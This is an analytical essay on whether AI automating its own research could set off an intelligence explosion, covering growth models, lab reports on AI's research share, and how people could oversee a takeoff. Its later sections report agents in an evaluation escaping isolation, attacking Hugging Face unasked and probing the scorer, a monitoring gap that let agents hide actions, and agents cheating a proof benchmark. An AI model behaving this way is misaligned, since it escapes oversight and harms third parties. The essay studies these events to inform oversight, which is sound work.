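It could avoid this if AI kept taking over human tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, works out how quickly. In the model, growth can explode even though AI never does every research task, because the share that needs people keeps shrinking. The rate at which the human share falls matters more for predicting an explosion than its size on any given date.

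The model separates two kinds of progress that simpler models merge. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does per chip. More copies of a system don't help with a task the system can't do. The simpler models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible.

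Progress in capability can't produce an explosion alone either. If AI can suddenly do twice as many tasks, a laboratory with the same chips has to spread the same AI labour across all those tasks. So an explosion with fixed chips and staff requires progress in both efficiency and capability to outpace the rising difficulty of research. For each, Tadepalli estimates a ratio that must exceed 1, and gets 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

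Both estimates are very uncertain. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. The only obstacle was slow efficiency progress in 37 per cent and the tasks that need people in 7 per cent, while both were obstacles in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

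On these figures, the need for human work would seldom prevent an explosion. But the capability estimate is generous to AI. It starts from the *time horizon* measured by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task that AI completes with 50 per cent success, based on how long a skilled person takes. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. In the model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work, an estimate based on the lengths of 96 METR tasks.

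METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a laboratory where half of the research needed people would be down to about 4 per cent a year later. (The calculation for an explosion uses a slower rate, which excludes the gains from more training compute.) Laboratories are unlikely to automate their work this quickly. METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas deciding which of two puzzling results to trust may take only an hour but still need an experienced researcher. If features other than length keep AI out of some tasks, the human share will fall more slowly and people will hold up research more often.

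### Chips as the limit

Even fully automating AI research may not be enough for takeoff. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would take off if AI could fully replace its human researchers. The laboratory could run millions of AI researchers, but they would all have to test their ideas on the same chips.

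The answer again depends on substitution, this time between thinking and computing. Better researchers might design smaller experiments or skip those likely to fail. If thinking can replace computing easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), an explosion is possible, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it can't, the supply of chips soon limits research, and an explosion would require ideas to get *easier* to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then already have set off an explosion.

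One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers' thinking is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the firms bought a lot more of it for each researcher, as they should if computing can easily replace thinking. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible.

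But the biggest models also grew. If researchers need to test ideas on something close to the newest model, progress depends on how many such experiments a firm can run, and each one required more computing as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the firm also runs more experiments.

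The evidence can't settle which estimate is right. It consists of 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for research computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every firm and year. An error in the ratio wouldn't change the estimates if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly.

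I put little weight on either number, but the idea behind the second is sound. Some improvements only work in large models, so a laboratory can't always find them through small experiments. If most improvements are like this, the late speedup in the 1/*h* formula might never happen. Even if AI took over the last human tasks in research, the speed of the chips would still limit progress.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

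Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop as it stood in September 2026. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing. In their model this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research input × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

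The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the conventional test. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last number at about 6.5 on that scale. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

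To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening, and they don't rule out its becoming self-sustaining soon.

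The conclusion that the gain per point is below the threshold is more secure than the size of the gap between 9 and 15 per cent. The 9 per cent is an average, and most of the gain may be recent. If the whole fourfold improvement came with the last eight points, each of those points raised productivity by about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. But engineers' productivity is only part of research input. If salaries are about a third of research spending, as one estimate cited in the paper found for the cost of training models, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research input by about 60 per cent, or an average of only 3 per cent a point.

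The threshold is uncertain too. Some of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite put algorithmic improvement at tenfold a year rather than threefold. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would exceed it. Another estimate they cite, 2.5 times a year, would put the threshold at about 18 per cent. Laboratories could narrow these ranges by publishing their spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them to do.

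Acceleration could also be real but brief. AI is likely to help most with algorithms whose results are easy to check. Suppose a system spends half its computing on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if AI improved the first half until it needed no computing at all, the system would only become twice as efficient, and progress would then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". The calculation is the same as for people's tasks, with *h* equal to one half. But this bottleneck is in the computing, so a laboratory can still have it after replacing all its people.

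AI might likewise keep getting better at improving algorithms while improving more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in software, mathematics and similar fields, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration wouldn't complete a takeoff, because superintelligence has to be broad.

### One system or the whole economy

These calculations mostly treat a laboratory's chips as fixed. But better AI earns money that buys more chips, and it may also help engineers design better ones. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates how likely each of three feedback loops is to sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The chip production loop should also be the slowest, because it requires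 building factories.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback loops in one model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the model, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

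The result depends mostly on that last condition, as it does in Tadepalli's model. The six-year figure also comes from a simulation that starts with software research already fully automated, so it can't be used to estimate how long people will remain necessary in that research. But the work shows why the human share of research in a laboratory only partly determines the pace of takeoff. A feedback loop that is too weak to drive takeoff inside one laboratory may be strong enough when it includes chip factories and the rest of the economy.

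The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this long before anyone had data on it, most fully in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson thought growth happens across the whole economy. He estimated that world output doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since industry took over. The two transitions sped up growth roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. If machine intelligence brought another jump of that size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

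Hanson therefore expected fast change, but he thought a great many firms would share in it, because useful innovations are mostly small, come from many places and spread. Even a very inventive firm buys most of what it uses from others, and competitors copy what it does well. He saw no reason for one AI project to be an exception and overtake everyone else combined.

Yudkowsky thought that one system could do that. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks how much further improvement a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. Like Bostrom, he pointed to the large effects of fairly modest changes to an ape's brain, and he saw no sign that each step had needed much more evolutionary effort than the one before. He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on whether each fission sets off, on average, slightly more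 or slightly less than one other. An AI might be able to redesign itself, whereas a firm can give its employees better tools but can't redesign their brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky tested their views on Engelbart, whose laboratory had used its own tools to build better tools. Hanson asked why such a laboratory hadn't pulled ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky replied that its tools didn't change the researchers' brains, which did most of the important work. In terms of the growth models, the human share of the work was too high for the loop to accelerate. This is a good answer about Engelbart, but it doesn't refute Hanson's main point, since an AI laboratory with no human researchers would still need other firms' chips and electricity.

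The growth formulas are compatible with both pictures, because *A* can describe one laboratory or the world. Cunningham and colleagues say that output in their model may be a country's GDP or a single firm's revenue. The two pictures differ on how much a leading laboratory needs from outsiders and how quickly rivals can copy it. Evidence that software alone could sustain acceleration would favour Yudkowsky, since software is the part that a laboratory can improve by itself. Forethought estimates the chance that software alone could do so at about 50 per cent.

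Acceleration would also make any lead more valuable. If capability doubles every year, a laboratory that is one month ahead of its nearest rival is about 6 per cent more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it twice as capable. Hanson's view could still hold only if ideas also spread much faster than they do now, but a laboratory whose AI did all its research would have fewer employees who could take its ideas to a competitor.

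## What AI laboratories report about their own mixed teams

No AI laboratory has replaced its researchers yet, so the leading laboratories are still human-AI collectives. They matter more for takeoff than any other collectives because they build the next AI systems. The growth models require an estimate of the human share of this work, and only the laboratories have the records to make one. CSET describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

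### Who writes the code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80 per cent figure counts only lines that reached production and the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

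These differences in counting have caused confusion. News articles in 2025 reported that AI was writing 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this probably wasn't true. In January 2026 one Anthropic engineer, Boris Cherny, said AI wrote all of his code, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was 70 to 90 per cent.

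We can't work out how much less code people write from Claude's share alone, even if that share is accurate. If engineers wrote as much as they did in 2024 and Claude added four times that amount, Claude's share would be 80 per cent. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so the 20 per cent that Claude may not have written could be as much as 1.6 times all the code that engineer merged a day in 2024. Some of that 20 per cent is generated automatically or is Claude's work that the company failed to trace, and one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. People probably do write much less code than before.

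Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality.

### From code to progress

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the researcher's total output is then multiplied by:

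8<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time previously spent coding. So eight times as much code yields less than three times as much research, even if each line is as useful as before.

Kwa found that this answer, unlike the limit on speed-up, hardly depends on how well code can substitute for a researcher's other work.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
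|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and turn to other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their day. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same increase. The two effects almost cancel.

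With no substitution, code output could at most double in this model, because researchers would have no use for more code than the rest of their work could keep up with. The eightfold rise seems to rule out the strictest kind of bottleneck, but that conclusion assumes that people write code only when it helps their research. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws every dependency between the tasks in a project. Kwa also admits that writing code with AI may just be more fun.

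AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment, ten developers who did some tasks with AI and others without it wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. If we divide the eightfold rise by 1.8, the gain in research output falls to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the analysis, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

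Since research also needs chips, the laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research grows roughly as the 0.55th power of the speed-up in labour. By that estimate, a 2.8-fold speed-up for each researcher makes the laboratory about 1.8 times as fast. AI could therefore write most of a company's code without doubling its rate of progress.

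### What it means for Claude to "lead"

A better measure would cover research as well as code. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic rated its work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

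Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at AL5 would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

It is tempting to conclude that the human share had fallen to 74 per cent, but the index doesn't measure that. People still took part in every area that Anthropic rated. What matters for the 1/*h* limit is how much of their time each task needed, which the company didn't report. Suppose that supervising a task takes people a tenth of the time they once needed to do it, that collaborating takes half, and that the remaining tenth of the work takes as long as ever. Human time then falls to:

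0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.45

Research could run at most about 2.2 times as fast. The limit would be 1.6 times if collaborative work took 80 per cent of its original time, and 3.9 times if it took 20 per cent. So the 64 per cent of work on which Claude only collaborates affects the limit far more than the headline figure does.

The ratings are also uncertain, because Anthropic relied on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements. But only an enormous change of method could explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, so the increase is much more certain than the exact figures.

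In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

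That figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it isn't a failure rate. It is also hard to convert into the share of work done by humans, because an intervention might be a one-line correction or an afternoon of debugging. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the company reached its milestone without much recent improvement on the work the milestone is supposed to represent. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also mentions.

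### Choosing problems and judging results

Anthropic's evidence suggests that people contribute least when the goal and the way to score it are already fixed. The company tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without changing its results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original program was, so they don't measure gains in real training.

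The company also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own results and the strong model's results after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

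Agents did worse when experts judged the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended much the same way. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every step of a project and still not produce a result that experts accept.

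Anthropic tried to measure this kind of judgment. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. They showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

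These were all moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 others, when the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a fraction *p* of a researcher's decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong steps, the model wins this often:

0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half only if *p* is above 68 per cent, so letting the model make every decision would help only a researcher who was on a detour most of the time. The calculation is rough, since many real decisions must fall between these extremes. But it suggests that people were still better at choosing the next step, and that someone who asked for a second opinion at the right moments might outperform both the models and unaided people.

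Anthropic argues that research would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good judgment, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only set the direction, each of them can direct much more work. The argument holds as long as the work of directing doesn't grow with the amount of research. But more experiments produce more results, and somebody has to decide which to trust and which to follow up. The company's own staff already have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue.

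By June, human code review had also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same number of hours reviewing it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. The company now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so Claude catches some that they don't. The test didn't cover bugs that people catch and Claude misses, so it doesn't show whether human reviewers are still worth the delay.

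There is too much work for people to check closely. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of them to people.

### What the staff believe

Employees' own estimates are the highest. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

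A 2025 trial by METR gives a reason to be careful with such answers. METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent on average.

The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with models from early 2025, and Kwa attributes part of it to developers' inexperience with AI. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers reported working about twice as fast. METR couldn't check this with another randomized trial because the developers were too unwilling to give up AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become more useful, though people might equally refuse to give up a tool that only makes work more pleasant. The 2025 trial is still relevant because it showed that developers couldn't tell whether AI was helping or hindering them.

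METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, arguing that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even accurate answers would describe individual researchers rather than the laboratory as a whole, which also has to wait for reviewers and chips.

### An outside look at Anthropic's pace

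METR, an outside group, has since tried to measure Anthropic's pace directly. The group investigated for about eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staff, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

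METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the result of Kwa's chain of reasoning, but both depend on uncertain inputs, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

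The calculation also helps reconcile METR's finding with Anthropic's reports, because a laboratory can be moving twice as fast as before when AI is responsible for less than a doubling. In April, Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview described the effect of AI as well short of a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress. In September, its report on Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling due to AI. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the estimate in that report as at least 1.5 times.

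Anthropic's public statements sounded more certain than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

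The doubling is less certain than the headlines suggested. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow.

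Faster progress also doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new technique. Those models appeared well before October 2025, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration after that date, but another new technique might.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but readers are left relying on METR's judgment. METR takes no payment for its work, although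 AI companies give it free use of their models.

According to METR, staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. So at the end of October 2026, the fastest-moving laboratory for which we have such data was still a mixed team, and its people were doing more than approving AI output.

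We can't tell from the speed of research how small the human share has become. If nothing can replace people's part of the work, research can run 1.7 times as fast only if that part is at most 1/1.7, or 59 per cent. It could also be 5 per cent, if the supply of chips or the agents' own speed is holding research back. METR saw no significant limits from algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but wasn't confident about this. It didn't list the time people need to review and judge results, even though Anthropic had already reported running short of it. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis of its pace, which would be much more useful if it included the hours people spend on each project and how those hours have changed.

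## How people could still steer a takeoff led by AI

People can influence the direction of AI research without doing it themselves, just as an aviation regulator can ground a fleet without being able to design an aircraft. They might have this kind of control over AI that outperforms them at research if they can still set its goals, judge its results, withhold the chips, money or legal permission it needs, or agree to slow down.

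### Setting goals

People without technical expertise can choose what AI is for, much as car buyers influence which cars get built. But when developers turn what they want into something a computer can score, a capable system may find a way to raise the score without doing what they wanted.

The most serious example so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cyber skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI says it intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation, and that the model behind the incident was a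 research model it had never planned to release.

The 2014 commenter who defended human-AI teams believed that the AI's abilities would go unused unless a person took the initiative. In July, people started the test but not the attack, and the agents formed an AI-only collective that OpenAI had tried to prevent. The agents seem to have cared about the score, which people had chosen, but choosing it gave people very little control over how the agents pursued it.

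### Judging results

Somebody therefore has to notice when a system is pursuing a goal in the wrong way. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of tests that work above human level as a possible bottleneck on the way to superintelligence, and call it the *evaluation problem*. Developers now test AI by asking people to rate its answers or by comparing them with human ones. Neither method works well when the answers are better than any person's, and people couldn't rate them fast enough. Fixed benchmarks also soon stop being useful, because AI systems get top marks or learn to exploit bugs in the test.

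This is a problem for the AI as well as for its supervisors. Recursive self-improvement needs a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. Without it, the loop may stall, or each generation may only get better at exploiting the test. The DeepMind researchers see two possible solutions. AI could write new tests, but nobody knows how to make a practical set that measures general intelligence rather than a collection of separate skills. Or developers could measure progress towards an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy.

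The evaluation problem could therefore slow a takeoff while making it harder to supervise. The slowdown isn't guaranteed, though, because AI can keep improving quickly at whatever is easy to test.

Even results that people can understand may be too numerous to read. Suppose that each of the 70,000 messages in the July incident contained 100 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need:

70,000 × 100 ÷ 250 = 28,000 minutes, or about 467 hours

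That is nearly twelve 40-hour weeks of reading, but the attack lasted three days. Twenty readers could finish in about three working days, but each would see only a twentieth of the messages and might miss a plan spread across messages assigned to different readers. If people really think at about ten bits a second, they can't read much faster.

An AI could condense those seven million words to 70,000, which one person could read in under five hours. The reader would depend on the AI to recognize what matters, which is hardest when agents do something nobody expected. The reader would also have to trust that the AI had seen all the messages, hadn't been manipulated by any of them, and wasn't on the agents' side.

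People have good reason to worry about missing records. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

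People can check a summary by reading some of the messages themselves. A random 1 per cent would be 700 messages, which would again take under five hours. If *k* of the 70,000 messages reveal a problem, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about:

1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>

Random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one revealing message if there are 300, but just under a 10 per cent chance if there are ten. They can expose an AI that fails to report a common kind of misbehaviour, but will probably miss a rare kind. The reader also has to recognize a revealing message, which may look harmless out of context.

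OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system, which requires less understanding from people. Detectors continuously monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

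A person can read 7,500 words in 30 minutes, or 75 of the messages in the example. That is far too little to find out what 1,200 agents are doing, but the staff don't need to, because under this rule they should stop the agents whenever they are in doubt. This is a sensible way for people to supervise AI that they can't fully follow. It requires detectors that catch the serious cases and raise few enough false alarms that staff don't start dismissing them. The monitoring also uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the agents it monitors, and a company in a close race might prefer to use that computing for something else.

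### AI systems that check one another

Evans and colleagues want to build such checks into institutions. They compare today's main alignment method, training models on human feedback, to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it can't work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on courts, markets and bureaucracies, in which people fill roles with known duties, rather than on everybody being virtuous. A trial can go ahead with any qualified judge, and similarly, an AI agent's identity would matter less than its ability to perform its role.

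In some of these roles, AIs would check other AIs. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Evans and colleagues think governments need AI for this because a financial regulator using spreadsheets can't detect collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms. People and AI agents would both hold roles, and no single concentration of intelligence would regulate itself.

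A 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe, offers some support. Agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One found a bug that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents then became whistleblowers without being told to. They pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott. They could not punish the cheats or reach the experimenters, and Paglieri and colleagues think that either ability could have contained the cheating.

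As in other AI-only collectives, auditors built on the same model may make the same mistakes, so a second auditor might catch little that the first missed. Genewein and colleagues add that AI referees would have to resist both colluding with the agents they watch and being persuaded by them.

The proposal also doesn't say clearly what people would do in these institutions when they can no longer follow the details of a case. They could plausibly enforce the findings. A human court's ruling matters because police and prisons back it, and an AI auditor's finding would matter only if somebody was ready to withdraw a licence or cut off a supply of chips. So these institutions can help people judge results, but they can't replace the other means of control.

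### Why people stop checking

People may also give up checking long before they become unable to do it. Hila (2026) models why in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. The model's users range from those who accept AI output by default to those who adopt a conclusion only after working through the reasoning themselves. Careful checking benefits everyone, because people can then rely on one another's work, but each person who checks has to put in all the effort themselves.

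This makes checking a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose two analysts each get 3 points if both check their AI's work and 1 point if neither does. If only one checks, that analyst gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. (The numbers are only an illustration; Hila specifies their order.)

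The habit can also become hard to break. In Hila's model, the benefit of delegating when *n* people do it is:

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

*P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort, and *r* measures the advantage of working the same way as everyone else. As delegation spreads, quality eventually falls, because errors circulate and people lose the skill to find them. But delegation can remain attractive for a long time. Suppose a checked report has a quality of 100 and takes ten hours, which is 10 points of quality per hour. An unchecked report with a quality of 90 that takes two hours gives 45 points per hour. Its quality would have to fall below 20 before checking became the better choice, even if *r* were zero.

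The model is conceptual, and no data support it yet. Dividing quality by effort also makes delegation look too good where a single error can be disastrous. For example, a bridge that is half as safe but takes a quarter of the effort would score twice as high, even though it would be unacceptable. The model is more convincing for a supervisor who approves hundreds of small changes a day, almost all of which are fine.

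Hila expects some people to keep checking because they care about accuracy or want to understand, and thinks institutions can get the rest to check by changing the payoffs. In the example, suppose an auditor catches unchecked work with probability *q* and imposes a penalty of *F* points. Checking is then the better choice, whatever the other analyst does, if *qF* is more than 2. An auditor who catches one case in ten would need a penalty of more than 20 points, four times the most that an analyst can gain by not checking. The auditors would also need a reason not to hand their own work to an AI and accept whatever it produces.

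### Chips, money and legal permission

People need to understand much less to withhold what AI research needs than to judge the research itself. A government can refuse to license a shipment of chips without reading anything an AI wrote, and the supply of chips could limit the pace of AI research even in a laboratory without human researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep advanced chips and the equipment for making them out of China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

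Chip controls are better at limiting the most advanced systems than at limiting access to any fixed level of capability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold a year. If a law requires a licence for training runs above some amount of computing, a system just over that threshold today could be matched in two years with about a ninth of the computing, and no one would need a licence to do it. Lowering the threshold to keep up would require more and more companies to get licences.

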